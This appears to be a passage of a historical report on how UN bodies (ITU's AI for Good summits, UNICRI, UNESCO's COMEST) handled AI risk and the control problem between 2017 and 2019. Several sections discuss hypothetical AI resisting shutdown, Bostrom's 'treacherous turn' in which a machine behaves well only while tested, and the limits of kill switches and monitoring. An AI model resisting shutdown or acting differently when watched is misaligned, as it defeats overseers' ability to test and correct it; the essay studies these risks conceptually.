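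The two sides were closer than they sounded. Schmidhuber said "a few decades", which is a long time in computer science, and Bengio and Marcus gave no date. Whether to work on control depends both on how long the machine will take to build and on how long the control problem will take to solve, and none of them estimated the second. As of late 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the one-second rule no longer marks the limit of what machines can do.

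ITU's report quotes both sceptics in an early chapter explaining what AI is. It omits Schmidhuber's "few decades" and Russell's objection in the closing session. It also presents the one-second rule as Marcus's own estimate, without his condition about data. A diplomat who had missed the summit would have learned from these pages that the experts considered human-level AI remote, but not that other experts at the summit disagreed.

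### Russell and King Midas

Russell gave his main talk late on the first day, in a plenary on a "future roadmap" for AI. Two days later he recalled spending much of it on "risks and down sides" because he had been sure everyone else would talk about the opportunities. Intellectual Property Watch's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reported that he expected AI to make better decisions than humans across a wide range of activities.

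ITU's report devotes one paragraph to Stuart Russell's warning about intelligent machines. He compared "the problem of specifying the purpose correctly" to the Greek myth of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, even when he touched his food. Russell said that intelligent machines will be extremely good at doing what people ask, and that people have a long history of asking for the wrong thing. He called for "human-compatible AI".

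People usually leave things out when they state a goal, and these omissions do more harm when the machine pursuing the goal is more capable. A weak machine doesn't get far before its owner notices the mistake and corrects it. A machine that makes better decisions than its owner will find ways of reaching the goal that the owner never considered, including ways that sacrifice whatever the owner forgot to mention.

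In the best-known version of the Midas story, the god who granted the wish lets him wash it away in a river. The modern equivalent would be to switch the machine off, but a capable machine has a reason to prevent this, as Russell and colleagues had argued in their research paper. ITU's paragraph leaves out this point. Without it, the story is only a warning to choose goals carefully, and a sensible reader would wonder why the owner couldn't stop the machine and try again.

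The next sentence in the report makes the point harder to see. It begins with "Indeed" and turns to Urs Gasser of Harvard, who had mentioned in an earlier session how people ask Siri for answers, and then worried that they might delegate their questions and judgments to machines. Relying too much on a machine is a real problem, but it is different from Midas's, because keeping his critical judgment after making the wish would not have helped him.

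Other speakers came close to Russell's subject when they discussed values. Francesca Rossi of IBM said that a machine advising doctors must follow the same ethical guidelines as the doctors, and that researchers still had to work out how to build in such values. Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office thought the Universal Declaration of Human Rights should be the basis. "We are not free floating in a world without any values or principles," she said.

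Hicks's answer was natural for a UN official, and it is a good start on deciding whose values a machine should serve. Russell, however, was asking how to express any set of values so that a machine pursuing them does what people meant. The Declaration was written for people, who use common sense to fill its gaps and to decide what to do when two rights conflict. Giving the text to a very capable machine as a goal would not solve the Midas problem.

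UNICRI's director, Cindy Smith, spoke in the same plenary as Russell. According to Intellectual Property Watch, she said that "Artificial intelligence is as a weapon" and that people should deal with it as they deal with other weapons. ITU's report includes another of her remarks, "If you build it, criminals will use it." UNICRI had brought Bostrom's warning to the UN less than two years earlier. Smith now described AI as dangerous in the wrong hands, while Russell argued that it could be dangerous no matter who used it.

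### The case for present needs

Margaret Chan, the outgoing head of the WHO, had the best argument for turning to other matters first. She had visited many countries where most health facilities lacked electricity and running water. She said she would be "hard pressed" to recommend AI to them when they could not run standard machines for sterilising equipment or analysing samples. She also asked what good early diagnosis of breast cancer does in a country that offers no treatment.

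The moderator, Anja Kaspersen of the Red Cross, remarked that some of the issues of the previous two days might seem a little like science fiction, whereas poverty was "very existent with us today". That morning's news had included a cholera outbreak in Yemen. She then introduced Robert Opp of the World Food Programme, who said that about 800 million people, or one in nine, did not have enough to eat.

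Robert Kirkpatrick, the director of UN Global Pulse, the UN's office for big data, proposed a global fund for AI. It would pay for research on the most urgent development problems of the most vulnerable people, and then spread the solutions that worked.

Chan was criticizing enthusiasts for medical AI. She did not mention superintelligence, and her reasoning counts against much of what the summit was promoting. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, made a similar point on the last day. He compared AI to the raisins in raisin bread, which is mostly bread, and said people sometimes need a truck or a shovel more.

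Russell agreed with much of this. In the closing session he doubted that AI was a large part of the solution to hunger, and told his colleagues to listen to the people working on the problem. He compared AI to medicine, where only the patient matters. He also knew that such work could be slow, because his university and the UN-linked organisation that monitors nuclear tests had taken two years to negotiate a contract that involved no money.

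He disagreed with the sceptics that preparing for a distant danger could wait. Russell and colleagues had already argued that betting against progress in AI is unwise. Preparing for advanced AI would waste some researchers' salaries if it never arrived, but failing to prepare could lead to a permanent loss if it did.

That reasoning does not show that UN officials, who have limited time, should put the danger before cholera. Someone with a month to work on either a hospital's water supply or the goals of future machines could reasonably choose the water supply. But the summit did not have to choose between them. It had 16 groups, including one on indicators of success and one on investment, and adding a seventeenth on long-term risk would have taken very little away from efforts to help the hungry.

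### "Generalized AI", a convention and a "kill switch"

Two suggestions in ITU's report could have led to work on the control of advanced AI. The first came from Kirkpatrick, who said that existing legal instruments did not address the risks and opportunities presented by AI, "in particular by generalized AI". He could foresee international "soft law" (rules that do not legally bind states) and "potentially a Convention on AI".

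It is remarkable that Kirkpatrick, a UN official who worked on hunger, refugees and disease, named AGI as a gap in international law in 2017. But the passage is hard to interpret. ITU joined several remarks with ellipses, and in the first he complains that data had fallen into the hands of an unregulated "extractive industry", so he may have been thinking mainly of companies that collect personal data. It is also unclear how a convention, which is normally a binding treaty, would count as soft law.

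There is no record of anyone taking the idea further. None of the 16 groups' summaries includes a convention, and in the chapter on next steps ITU quoted Pedro Domingos, a scientist at the University of Washington who held nearly the opposite view. He thought AI was changing too fast for any fixed set of rules, which would soon forbid and allow the wrong things.

The idea of a "kill switch" came from the group on the ethical development of AI. Andy Chen of the IEEE Computer Society, who summed up the group's discussion, described a contingency plan for controlling AI. People would decide in advance what level of risk was high enough to stop a system, then monitor what it does and judge how risky that is.

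This was good advice for the systems of 2017. A hospital or a bank should know when it will stop using a program and who will decide. But the plan assumes that a system will let people monitor it accurately and then turn it off, which is what most needs proof for the machines Russell had in mind. The group had little opportunity to hear this objection from him because he was on the future of work panel, which met at the same time.

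The group's summary mentioned the kill switch but left it out of the concluding recommendation, which was to give priority to AI's effects on developing countries. Luka Omladič, a member of COMEST, had also told the group that a human should always be accountable for an AI's decisions, a rule that assigns responsibility for damage but does not help prevent it.

### Sandberg's talk on poverty

Anders Sandberg came from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that had sent Bowerman to UNICRI's meetings. ITU's report cites him on software that reads text aloud to people who cannot read, and on "transfer learning", in which machines reuse what they have already learned. It does not cite him on existential risk.

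Sandberg spoke in a session on poverty and kept to the subject, according to the transcript, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Plenary 8* (2017). He asked what AI could do for a little girl in a poor country who had access to a phone. He said it could recognise her face, giving her a private account on a phone shared by her village. It could also read an official form to her and explain what it was for. She could use the phone to document her transactions, which would help fight corruption.

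Near the start of his remarks, Sandberg said that humans dominate the planet because they are slightly smarter than other animals and better at coordinating. The difference between humans and the higher apes is not large, but it is enough for humans to control the apes' fate. People who worry about superintelligence often use this comparison, since a machine with a similar advantage might control humanity's fate. Sandberg instead used it to introduce the economic idea of human capital. AI would be a way to make more of it, and because software can be copied, a skill learned by one machine can spread to many others at almost no cost.

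When Kaspersen asked how the girl could protect herself, he answered, "we don't know yet", and repeated Russell's warning about a possible surge in malicious software. He also worried about propaganda in educational programs.

ITU's summary of the talk is fairly accurate on literacy. In its account of machine learning, it attributes to the speaker the view that the "ultimate aim of AI" is self-learning software, which he did not say in the talk. It also omits the comparison with apes. But most of the narrowing of the subject happened before anyone wrote a report, when the organisers asked an expert on existential risk to speak for about ten minutes on poverty, and he did.

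### What ITU chose to print

ITU devoted 11 of the report's 87 pages to applications of AI that speakers had mentioned, such as spotting cancer cells and growing better basil. The section on "potential perils" is just over a page long and covers autonomous weapons, terrorism and cybercrime as well as Russell's Midas example. The report cites Russell in six other places, on nuclear tests, malicious software, jobs (twice), education and the duty to help people.

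The editors did include a mention of human extinction. Joseph Konstan, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, remarked that with autonomous weapons "humanity could be annihilated in a matter of minutes". This claim is stronger than anything they took from Russell, and less careful, since a drone with a gun cannot do that. It might be true of nuclear weapons under automatic control, a possibility that Wallach had raised. However, weapons were an established UN subject, and readers needed no new theory to see why they were dangerous.

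ITU also left out Chan's remark about clinics without electricity and water, although it quoted her on compassion and medical malpractice. Her remark was about present conditions, not speculation, but it cast doubt on how much AI could do for the poorest countries, which was awkward because helping them was the purpose of the summit. Its omission makes it less likely that ITU objected to long-term risk in particular. The organisers were collecting material to show that AI could serve the Sustainable Development Goals, and they tended to shorten or omit whatever did not help with that.

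ITU described the tone of the summit's press coverage as "overwhelmingly positive". Synced's *Scientists and Stakeholders in Geneva for Good Artificial Intelligence* (2017) used the heading "Artificial Intelligence Can Help or Hurt Humanity", but the text below it listed ways AI could advance the 17 goals, starting with maps of poverty.

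## The 2018 and 2019 AI for Good summits and the turn to projects

ITU held its second AI for Good summit in Geneva from 15 to 17 May 2018. It had four teams that each had to propose projects, instead of the previous year's 16 discussion groups. Researchers from two Cambridge centres that study the long-term future of AI helped lead one of the teams, but none of that team's nine projects was about controlling advanced AI. ITU kept the emphasis on projects at the third summit in May 2019, which had a much larger audience.

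### From discussion to projects

The organisers wanted the second summit to produce results. In the closing discussion, transcribed in ITU's *Towards AI for Good* (2018), one of them said the first summit had been for bringing people together and talking about opportunities, while the second was meant to be more practical. "This is not supposed to remain academic or theoretical," the organiser said.

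The first day still consisted of speeches and demonstrations. On the second day, teams on satellite images, health, smart cities and trust in AI presented their ideas to an audience of experts, and on the third they reported back to everyone. In his closing speech, Houlin Zhao, the head of ITU, reported more than 800 participants from over 60 countries (ITU, *Closing*, 2018). Amir Banifatemi of XPRIZE, which again organised the summit with ITU, put attendance at more than 500 in *Can We Use AI for Global Good?* (2018).

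The organisers had hoped for about ten projects and got 35, as ITU announced in *Global summit generates 35 pioneering proposals using power of artificial intelligence* (2018). Fifteen were about health, nine about trust, seven about cities and four about satellites. Banifatemi expected the projects to take between six months and three years.

Stuart Russell, who had told the first summit about King Midas, led the satellite team. According to *Ideas for impact* (2018), a report by the digital policy observatory Digital Watch, his team wanted to predict deforestation, track livestock to reduce cattle raiding, and supply data for insuring small farms. Its fourth project was a shared platform, because Russell had noticed that many good pilot projects never become services that most people can use. These projects were sensible but unrelated to the warning he had given a year earlier.

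ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2018* lists the criteria for judging proposals. The experts considered whether a project was feasible, could grow and had supporters, whether it addressed a "truly global" challenge, and whether it dealt with a market failure that governments and industry could not fix. Research on the control problem would have done well on the last two, because the danger is global and a company that builds an unsafe machine would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. It would have done worse on feasibility and growth, because nobody could promise a solution within three years or say what it would mean to expand one from a village to a country.

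### Two meanings of "long-term"

Before the summit, ITU announced in *Near-term opportunities to apply artificial intelligence for ‘good’ focus of Global Summit* (2018) that participants would look for near-term AI solutions with "benefits of long-term relevance to sustainable development". Here "long-term" described only the benefits of AI, whereas at UNICRI's workshop in Cambridge the year before, "long term issues" had meant the future of AI and of humanity.

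The two meanings also cover different years. The deadline for the Sustainable Development Goals was 2030, a decade before the year by which the median expert in Müller and Bostrom's survey saw a 50% chance of human-level AI. ITU probably used the phrase in its everyday sense and did not intend to redefine it. But a delegate who read that the summit would address the long term had no reason to think anything was missing.

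The goals themselves did not cover the subject. In the closing discussion, François Grey of the University of Geneva asked where AI appeared in their targets and indicators. An organiser replied that, as far as they remembered, the goals did not mention it, and that AI would be "just a tool" for achieving them. Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat who soon afterwards ran the secretariat of the UN panel on digital cooperation, took a similar view in ITU's *Collaborating and Investing in Beneficial AI* (2018). He wanted India to treat AI "as a tool for problem solving at scale", without exaggerating or belittling its powers. This approach works well for choosing a screening program for diabetic eye disease, one of his examples, but it leaves little room for the possibility that AI becomes hard to control.

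### The trust team

The trust team was the most likely to raise that possibility. ITU's planning slides list Huw Price, Stephen Cave and Francesca Rossi of IBM as the team's chairs. Price, a philosopher, had co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). He was also academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Cave ran. The Leverhulme Centre was set up to study AI "short-term as well as long-term". CSER's *UN Conference* (2018) describes the team as a joint one between the two centres and lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, among its members.

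The team's aim in the slides is narrow, "to improve transparency and traceability in order to remove bias", though "safety and security" is also a suggested subject. Price interpreted the task more broadly in the opening session, ITU's *Trust in AI* (2018). He said that users must be able to trust developers, developers must trust one another across borders, and the systems must deserve trust. The team prepared three projects on each kind of trust and wanted concrete results within 12 months.

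| Kind of trust | Subject of the project | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Between users and developers | Mental health | A review of where trust has broken down, and an app that suggests local activities |
| Between users and developers | Poultry farming in East Africa | A record-keeping app for farmers |
| Between users and developers | Automation and social stability | Studies of how job losses affect migration and crime |
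| Across borders and cultures | Ideas of trust | A philosophical study of whether "trust" is the right word for relations with robots |
| Across borders and cultures | Stories about AI | Workshops around the world and a book |
| Across borders and cultures | Self-driving cars | A survey of rules and customs, and a signal to show pedestrians that a car is driving itself |
| In the systems themselves | Policymakers and engineers | Workshops, and proposals for "translators" between the two groups |
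| In the systems themselves | Diverse data | A collection of open datasets |
| In the systems themselves | Fair algorithms | Research on what people consider fair in bail decisions |

UNICRI's Irakli Beridze presented the project on automation, which had Cave's centre as one of its partners. He planned to use the network of more than 55 countries that UNICRI had built for its work on CBRN risks. Foreign ministries would name contacts, and UNICRI would assess the effects of automation in each country and help write plans to deal with them. The CBRN programme had also provided Bostrom's audience in 2015, but the new project was about unemployment.

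An audience member objected that Beridze had assumed, as UN officials tend to, that poverty causes crime. Beridze thought the connection was clear but promised to report it if the data showed otherwise.

### How close the projects came to advanced AI

Jess Whittlestone of the Leverhulme Centre argued in her session on trustworthy systems, transcribed in ITU's *Building Trust for Beneficial AI* (2018), that AI moves too fast for policymakers who only react to problems. They need to ask what AI can do now, what it might do in the near, medium and long term, and how this would affect the economy, the law and public services. Many engineers know only their own part of the field, so they cannot answer these questions alone, and few senior policymakers have technical training.

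Whittlestone's question about the long-term future could easily have led to a discussion of AGI. But her plan for the year was to find out why engineers and officials misunderstand each other, starting with words such as "fairness" and "privacy", and to concentrate on the United Kingdom. Digital Watch's *Building trust for beneficial AI* (2018) reports her call to anticipate challenges without falling for hype, but not her question.

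The 12-month limit shaped other projects too. David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know how laws and cultures affect people's trust in AI. He said that studying this for all of AI was "not even a one-lifetime project", so he and Aimee van Wynsberghe, a specialist in robot ethics, narrowed the study to self-driving cars, and then to a light or similar signal on the car.

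Danks also distinguished two kinds of trust in a session transcribed under the same title, ITU's *Building Trust for Beneficial AI* (2018). He said he trusts his car to start because it has every morning, but he has no idea whether it would start in two feet of water. He trusts his wife even in situations she has never faced because he knows her values and goals. Danks had noticed that people in Pittsburgh, where Uber tested self-driving cars, stepped into the road in front of the cars because they had seen them stop before. People seemed less willing to do so when it snowed.

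The distinction applies well to the control problem. In Bostrom's "treacherous turn", the first kind of trust fails because a machine that has always behaved well suddenly stops doing so. Its owners would need the second kind, based on reliable knowledge of its goals. Danks did not make this connection, and the questions in the discussion that followed were about traffic.

In the team's closing session, ITU's *Panel Discussion* (2018), Elena Tomuta described how the organisation that monitors nuclear tests came to trust software it had developed with Russell. The software takes signals from about 294 stations around the world and works out which earthquakes or explosions caused them. It found about 80 percent of the events on the list that human analysts produce, roughly 15 percentage points more than the old system, although about 40 percent of the events it reported were not on that list.

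Some experts worried that software trained almost entirely on natural events would miss a bomb. So Tomuta's colleagues tested it on man-made events in places with few earthquakes, and it again did better than the old system. This is a good reason to trust the software because, unlike with a superintelligence, people can check its answers and it has no goal that it could serve by doing well only in tests.

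Trust was an awkward theme for discussing the control problem. Cave explained in the opening session that trust is an attitude, and that whether a system deserves it is a separate question. In Bostrom's scenario, people trust the machine too much. One participant complained in *Rough notes from the AI for Global Good Summit* (2018) that much of the discussion was about how to make people trust systems "that we're building for their own good". By contrast, the philosopher Liu Zhe of Peking University thought excessive trust was the greater risk in China and Japan, where popular culture presents robots as friends, and asked whether more distrust might sometimes be better. He was concerned about emotional attachment to care robots and reliance on autopilots.

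### Who mentioned superintelligence

Superintelligence came up in at least two sessions, both times in answer to an audience question. The first was on the opening afternoon, in ITU's *Transformations on the horizon* (2018), when someone asked Wendell Wallach whether robots might one day have rights and pay taxes. Wallach, who had moderated part of the 2017 summit, was sceptical of such "fantasies" but said it was worth starting research on whether people can control superintelligence, "just in case we accidentally invent it". He called this a "meaningful agenda" for researchers, but was deeply concerned that distant topics would distract the summit from present challenges.

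Wallach's position is close to Bostrom's 2015 recommendation, which called for a research field but did not propose a task for the UN. It is a reasonable division of labour, since diplomats cannot solve a problem in computer science. But researchers need money, and governments supply much of it. If officials never hear about the problem, they are unlikely to pay for work on it or to notice when it becomes urgent.

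The second exchange followed a talk on stories about AI by Kanta Dihal, a researcher at Cave's centre. She traced them from the golden handmaidens in the *Iliad* through a Czech play of 1920 in which robots destroy their makers to *The Terminator*. She said people want machines that have superhuman abilities but remain servants, and that their fear of rebellion shows they recognise the contradiction. She added that explaining a fear does not justify it. This was the longest treatment of losing control of AI in the team's sessions, though it dealt with how people imagine AI.

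An audience member then asked how stories could show superintelligence without consciousness. The question was well informed, because the argument for the control problem does not require a conscious machine. One panellist replied that superintelligence was "not in our technological grasp currently either", and that the project preferred stories that start from existing technology. A second panellist, probably Cave, gave a better answer. He said that people imagine machines as human, and that unless they learn to picture very alien kinds of intelligence, they will not understand such systems or be able to "control them in the way we need to". The moderator then turned to complaints that the project was too slow.

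Even Wallach's more general warning was only partly reported. He had listed several ways AI could do harm, including bad design, incompetence, and failure to take seriously "low probability events that can have a large impact". He also feared that "rogue actors" and "elites" would take over the technology for "self-serving purposes". The International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank, summarised ITU's press releases in *Global Summit Focuses on the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Advancing SDGs* (2018). The summary lists rogue actors and their self-serving purposes, almost in Wallach's words, along with manipulation, job losses and a lack of transparency, but it omits elites and low-probability, high-impact events.

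On the last day, Cave reported to the whole summit on behalf of the trust team. Digital Watch recorded four tasks: correcting gender imbalances, reaching marginalised communities, addressing structural inequalities and "decolonising AI". All four concern who builds AI and who benefits from it, and their difficulty does not depend on whether machines become much more intelligent than people.

### Whether near-term and long-term work belong together

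Eight months later, two members of the team, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the field should stop treating present and future problems as rivals, because the two are connected. They described two camps, one working on immediate issues such as privacy, bias and the safety of systems that are almost ready for use, and the other on less certain ones, including machines with broad superhuman abilities that escape human control.

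There is a good case for this. A method for explaining why a program refused someone a loan might later help reveal the goals of a much more capable system. Laws and institutions also tend to outlast the technology they were made for, so a government that learns to inspect today's AI will have experienced inspectors when it needs them. Safety researchers can also practise on present systems, unlike the sparrows in Bostrom's fable, who had to work out how to tame an owl without having one.

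The objection to a joint programme is that the long-term part tends to disappear. Near-term problems come with users, data and deadlines. A poultry farmer can tell after a year whether an app was useful, but nobody knows yet whether a paper on the control problem will help. If both kinds of work compete for the same money and places on a programme, the near-term work will usually win, even if everyone agrees that the long-term work matters.

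The trust team's list supports the objection. People who had founded or run institutes that study AI's future helped choose nine projects, and none was about advanced AI. The evidence is limited, because ITU had set the format and no published account shows that the team proposed such a project and was turned down. Price and Cave may have decided that a summit on development was the wrong place for one, and their centres continued to study long-term questions.

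Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were probably right about the research but too hopeful about what happens at events like this one. The connections were present in Geneva, in Danks's two kinds of trust and Tomuta's tests, but no speaker pointed them out, so they were of little use to diplomats. A single, separately listed project could have made them clear, for example by comparing how existing systems respond when their operators try to correct or switch them off. A small team could do that in a year.

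### The 2019 summit and Guterres's message

The third summit took place in Geneva from 28 to 31 May 2019. *3rd AI for Good Global Summit targets impact on a global scale* (ITU, 2019) reported more than 2,000 participants from over 120 countries. The themes included education and healthcare, and ITU again asked for projects that could start "in the near term". No session on AGI or superintelligence is known, although a speaker may well have mentioned them at an event of this size.

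In another short message, *Secretary-General's message for Third Artificial Intelligence for Good Summit*, António Guterres (2019) warned of "diminished privacy, less human agency and accountability", wider income inequality and fewer jobs for millions of people. In 2017 he had also mentioned privacy and employment, but not human agency.

Guterres came closest to the control problem with the phrase "less human agency." This could cover anything from a bank clerk being unable to overrule a computer to humanity no longer deciding its own future. He put the phrase between privacy and accountability, which suggests that he meant something closer to the clerk's situation.

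He was much more specific about lethal autonomous weapons, writing that they were "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and that international law should prohibit them. For other uses of AI he wanted flexible arrangements, with voluntary standards and, "when needed", binding laws. These could include a treaty on advanced AI, but weapons were his only example. An army can obey a ban on autonomous weapons by leaving the decision to fire with a soldier, but a similar rule for superintelligence would work only if somebody had already solved the control problem.

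## UNESCO's ethics commission on robots and AI, 2017–2019

COMEST, UNESCO's expert commission on the ethics of science and technology, had much more time than the speakers at the AI for Good summits, who had only a few minutes each. It completed a report on the ethics of robotics in 2017 and a preliminary study on the ethics of AI in 2019. Part of the robotics report is about machines whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, a subject close to the control problem. The AI study led UNESCO's member states to commission an international text on AI ethics.

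### How the robotics report came about

COMEST is an advisory body that is meant to "formulate ethical principles" that give decision-makers criteria beyond economic ones. According to British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics*, the idea for the report came from Pugwash, an international movement of scientists that grew out of opposition to nuclear weapons. Pugwash's president is automatically a member of COMEST. The commission then decided to write the report, which it adopted in September 2017.

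The bioethics news site Gènéthique reported in *UNESCO's ethics commission publishes a report on robotics* that the stated aim was to "propose an ethical framework" for contemporary robots and to encourage public debate about them. The word "contemporary" seems to exclude superintelligence, but the working group sometimes looked further ahead. A preliminary draft, quoted in Cátedra UNESCO de Bioética's *UNESCO science experts explore robots' rights*, states that nobody should rule out future robots having feelings and therefore moral status, meaning that how people treat them would matter for the robots' own sake.

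The draft passage is bold for a UN advisory body. It is about what people might owe to robots, so it has little to do with the control problem or Bostrom's worries about what machines might do to people.

One speaker UNESCO invited to its session "Robots: Ethical or Unethical?" did not want to hear more about the distant future. The speaker told the Social Trends Institute that public attention made it a good time for policymakers to take up AI, but that the hype could be a problem. Asked why, the speaker criticised Elon Musk and transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. This was the guest's opinion, not COMEST's.

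### Robots that follow rules and robots that learn

The philosopher John Tasioulas of King's College London examined the report in *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He takes from it a definition in which a robot can move, sense and act on its surroundings, communicate, and make its own decisions "without direct external control". The absence of direct control is an ordinary feature of robots in this definition, not yet a danger.

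COMEST then distinguished "deterministic" robots from "cognitive" ones. The physicist John Finney, who sat on the commission from 2012 to 2017 as deputy to Pugwash's president, later summarised the reasoning. A deterministic robot follows a program whose results people can predict, so it is clear who is responsible for them. A cognitive robot learns from experience, from human teachers and perhaps on its own, so its makers can estimate its behaviour only statistically. Finney (2019) wrote that in surroundings unlike those it learned in, its behaviour is in essence "random" and can be "potentially catastrophic".

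That phrase is the closest Finney's summary comes to mentioning loss of control over AI. The summary does not mention superintelligence or human extinction, which is unsurprising in an article about armed robots. A reader would probably assume the catastrophe is a massacre of civilians.

The distinction works well for a welding robot and a self-driving car, but less well for a machine more capable than the people overseeing it, because following fixed rules does not make such a machine predictable. Simple robots are predictable largely because their tasks are simple. A chess program that never learns from its games can still surprise its programmers, since it examines far more positions than they can. Its rules determine every move, but a person may have no way to find out the next one except by running the program.

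A very capable learning machine would also be unpredictable in a different way from the robot Finney describes. If snow interferes with a delivery robot, it might stop, turn left or hit a fence, and its makers can count how often each happens. A machine that is good at reaching its goal is more like a strong chess player, whose individual moves are hard to guess but who will probably win. Tasioulas gives the example of a Google DeepMind program that taught itself Atari games and found strategies its programmers had not expected. These strategies were not random, because they raised the score.

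This affects how much anyone can learn from tests. Suppose a robot completes 1,000 independent trials without an accident. If its true accident rate were 0.3 percent, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of this result, so the rate is probably lower. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble later use. COMEST was aware of part of this difficulty, since the cognitive robots it describes are most dangerous in unfamiliar surroundings. Engineers can reduce that danger by testing in snow, at night and in crowds. But in Bostrom's "treacherous turn" the machine recognises the test and behaves well until it is over. Another 1,000 clean trials would then be almost no evidence of what it will do afterwards.

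### Who answers for an unpredictable machine

COMEST built its recommendations around human responsibility. In Finney's summary, the other values include dignity, privacy, doing no harm, justice, and the ties between people, animals and the environment. Responsibility covers legal liability, transparency and accountability.

The report's proposals depend on the kind of robot. For deterministic robots, existing law should determine who is responsible. For robots that learn, makers and users should also follow codes of practice and ethical guidelines. For learning robots that can hurt people, such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, COMEST also proposed considering how many decisions to leave to the robot and where to require "meaningful human control".

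Tasioulas doubted that such a neat scheme could be defended. He saw no reason why law alone should govern deterministic robots, since even the driver of an ordinary car has both moral and legal duties. He found the proposal on dangerous robots plausible but rather vague.

Rules about responsibility can prevent some accidents, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to be careful. But a company worth $10 billion cannot lose more than that, so it has no more financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion accident than a $10 billion one. Insurance can raise this limit, but only to what insurers can pay. That would not cover an existential catastrophe, which would also leave nobody to bring a claim.

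In 2017 the European Parliament was considering another solution, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Tasioulas compares this to the deodand, an old English rule under which owners forfeited an animal or object that had caused harm, even if they were not at fault. Critics feared that manufacturers would use a robot's legal personality to escape responsibility. The idea also has a weakness when applied to a superintelligence, because a court can only fine or confiscate a machine it can overpower.

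COMEST's proposal on meaningful human control is more promising, since it would limit what a machine may do before anyone is hurt. The commission concluded that people must keep control over the use of force by weapons. A soldier can often check whether the machine has found a tank or a school bus, but an official asked to approve the plan of a far more capable machine may be unable to tell a good plan from a disastrous one. She would lose most of the machine's value by rejecting every plan she doesn't understand, but approving those plans would make her control merely nominal.

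The proposal could also miss dangerous systems that are not robots. A question-answering program on a server has no wheels or arms, so it falls outside COMEST's definition. It could still do harm by persuading the people who read its answers, as Bostrom had warned.

Tasioulas's position was stricter in at least one respect. He argued that people must be able to trace what caused a robot's actions, and that it is hard to justify creating and using such machines without an adequate answer to this problem. This is closer to Bostrom's position, because it would require engineers to solve a technical problem before they build. Traceability alone would not be enough, since an investigator may be able to explain an accident that nobody could have foreseen. But a method that revealed a machine's goals while it was still in the laboratory would help with both responsibility and control.

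### Whether a more intelligent machine would be more moral

COMEST was sceptical that robots could ever become morally perfect. Tasioulas traces this kind of scepticism to two ideas. The first is that no algorithm can properly handle the endless variety of situations that life produces. The second is that sound moral judgment depends on emotions such as guilt and empathy, which may be impossible for a machine that does not share human consciousness and ways of life.

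This bears on an objection to warnings about superintelligence that Tasioulas discusses near the end of his article. He quotes Stephen Hawking's comparison of humanity to ants on land that engineers are about to flood for a hydroelectric project. The engineers have nothing against the ants, but their goals don't take the ants into account. Tasioulas asks why a superintelligent machine's goals should conflict with ours in this way, since truly superhuman abilities should include the ability to reason about morality and act on it. He considers a concept of intelligence impoverished if it covers only success in reaching goals, whatever the goals are worth.

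Tasioulas's objection works only if COMEST and Bostrom were both wrong. If COMEST was right, a machine could surpass people in engineering and strategy and remain a poor judge of right and wrong. Bostrom had argued that even a machine that understood morality might have no reason to act on it. The objection also depends partly on what "intelligence" means, but a machine that is merely very good at reaching its goals would be dangerous whatever it is called.

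Tasioulas did not think the question urgent. He placed general AI "at best in the very remote future" and warned that such possibilities could distract people from present problems. His list of those problems, which includes biased software, lost jobs and threats to democracy, resembles UNESCO's list from the same year.

### The preliminary study on AI

The second COMEST text was a preliminary study on the ethics of AI, which UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, requested in August 2018. An enlarged COMEST working group, which included three outside experts, finished it in February 2019. Like the first text, the study was only advice, but this time the Director-General had asked for it and could put it before governments.

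She did so in a document for UNESCO's General Conference, published in Spanish as *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo relativo a la ética* (2019). The introduction to the study lists the main challenges:

- bias in algorithms, including gender bias
- privacy and personal data
- new forms of exclusion and inequality
- a fair distribution of benefits and risks
- accountability and responsibility
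- jobs and the future of work
- human dignity and human rights
- security and dual use

The list does not mention superintelligence, AGI or existential risk. "Security" is broad enough to include a machine that escapes human control, but next to "dual use" it more naturally suggests hackers and weapons. The introduction also states that nobody can fully predict the decisions of intelligent machines. COMEST had based a scheme of responsibility on that point two years earlier, but here it gets one sentence, between remarks about biased data and the many institutions and companies that govern AI.

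UNESCO's description of AI also directs attention away from superintelligence. UNESCO acknowledges in the document that no single definition exists, but says the debate tends to focus on machines that can imitate certain functions of human intelligence, such as perception, learning, reasoning and even creative work. This makes human ability the standard, so readers would naturally ask whether the machine is fair and honest, and might not think to ask what happens when it is much more capable than humans.

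COMEST's study examines AI mainly through the subjects in UNESCO's mandate. In education, it calls for schools to teach critical thinking and the basics of AI, and for engineers to learn ethics. In science, it says that AI challenges what it means to explain something, and that decisions based on AI need human evaluation and control. In culture, it raises questions about the rights and pay of artists. This approach suits UNESCO, which knows how to work with education ministries, but it makes the control problem easy to overlook because a danger to everyone does not fall under any one subject.

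### From the study to UNESCO's decision

The study recommended that UNESCO prepare an international standard-setting text. In early March 2019, UNESCO announced that its Executive Board would consider the study in April, according to a press release reprinted in UP' Magazine's *Participants at UNESCO World Conference on Artificial Intelligence call for rights-based governance* (2019).

The Board agreed that such a text was timely. Its members said that AI was developing very quickly, that it brought uncertainty and many new ethical problems, and that no internationally accepted ethical framework covered all its uses. They preferred a recommendation, which member states apply voluntarily but report on. Many hoped the reports would help countries learn from one another.

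The Board spent much of its discussion on procedure and fairness between countries. Members wanted African countries and experts from developing countries to take part, and asked for enough in-person meetings in Paris. Many wanted UNESCO to pay for the work from its regular budget, although they also welcomed voluntary contributions. A text funded by all of UNESCO's member states would be less exposed to a few donors' interests than UNICRI's work was.

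The Board also told UNESCO not to duplicate the work of other UN bodies, and UNESCO was to report on what other organisations were doing. Long-term AI risk would have been a good choice by that criterion, since no UN body had a programme on it. But it fit poorly with UNESCO's mandate, and no member is recorded as having proposed it.

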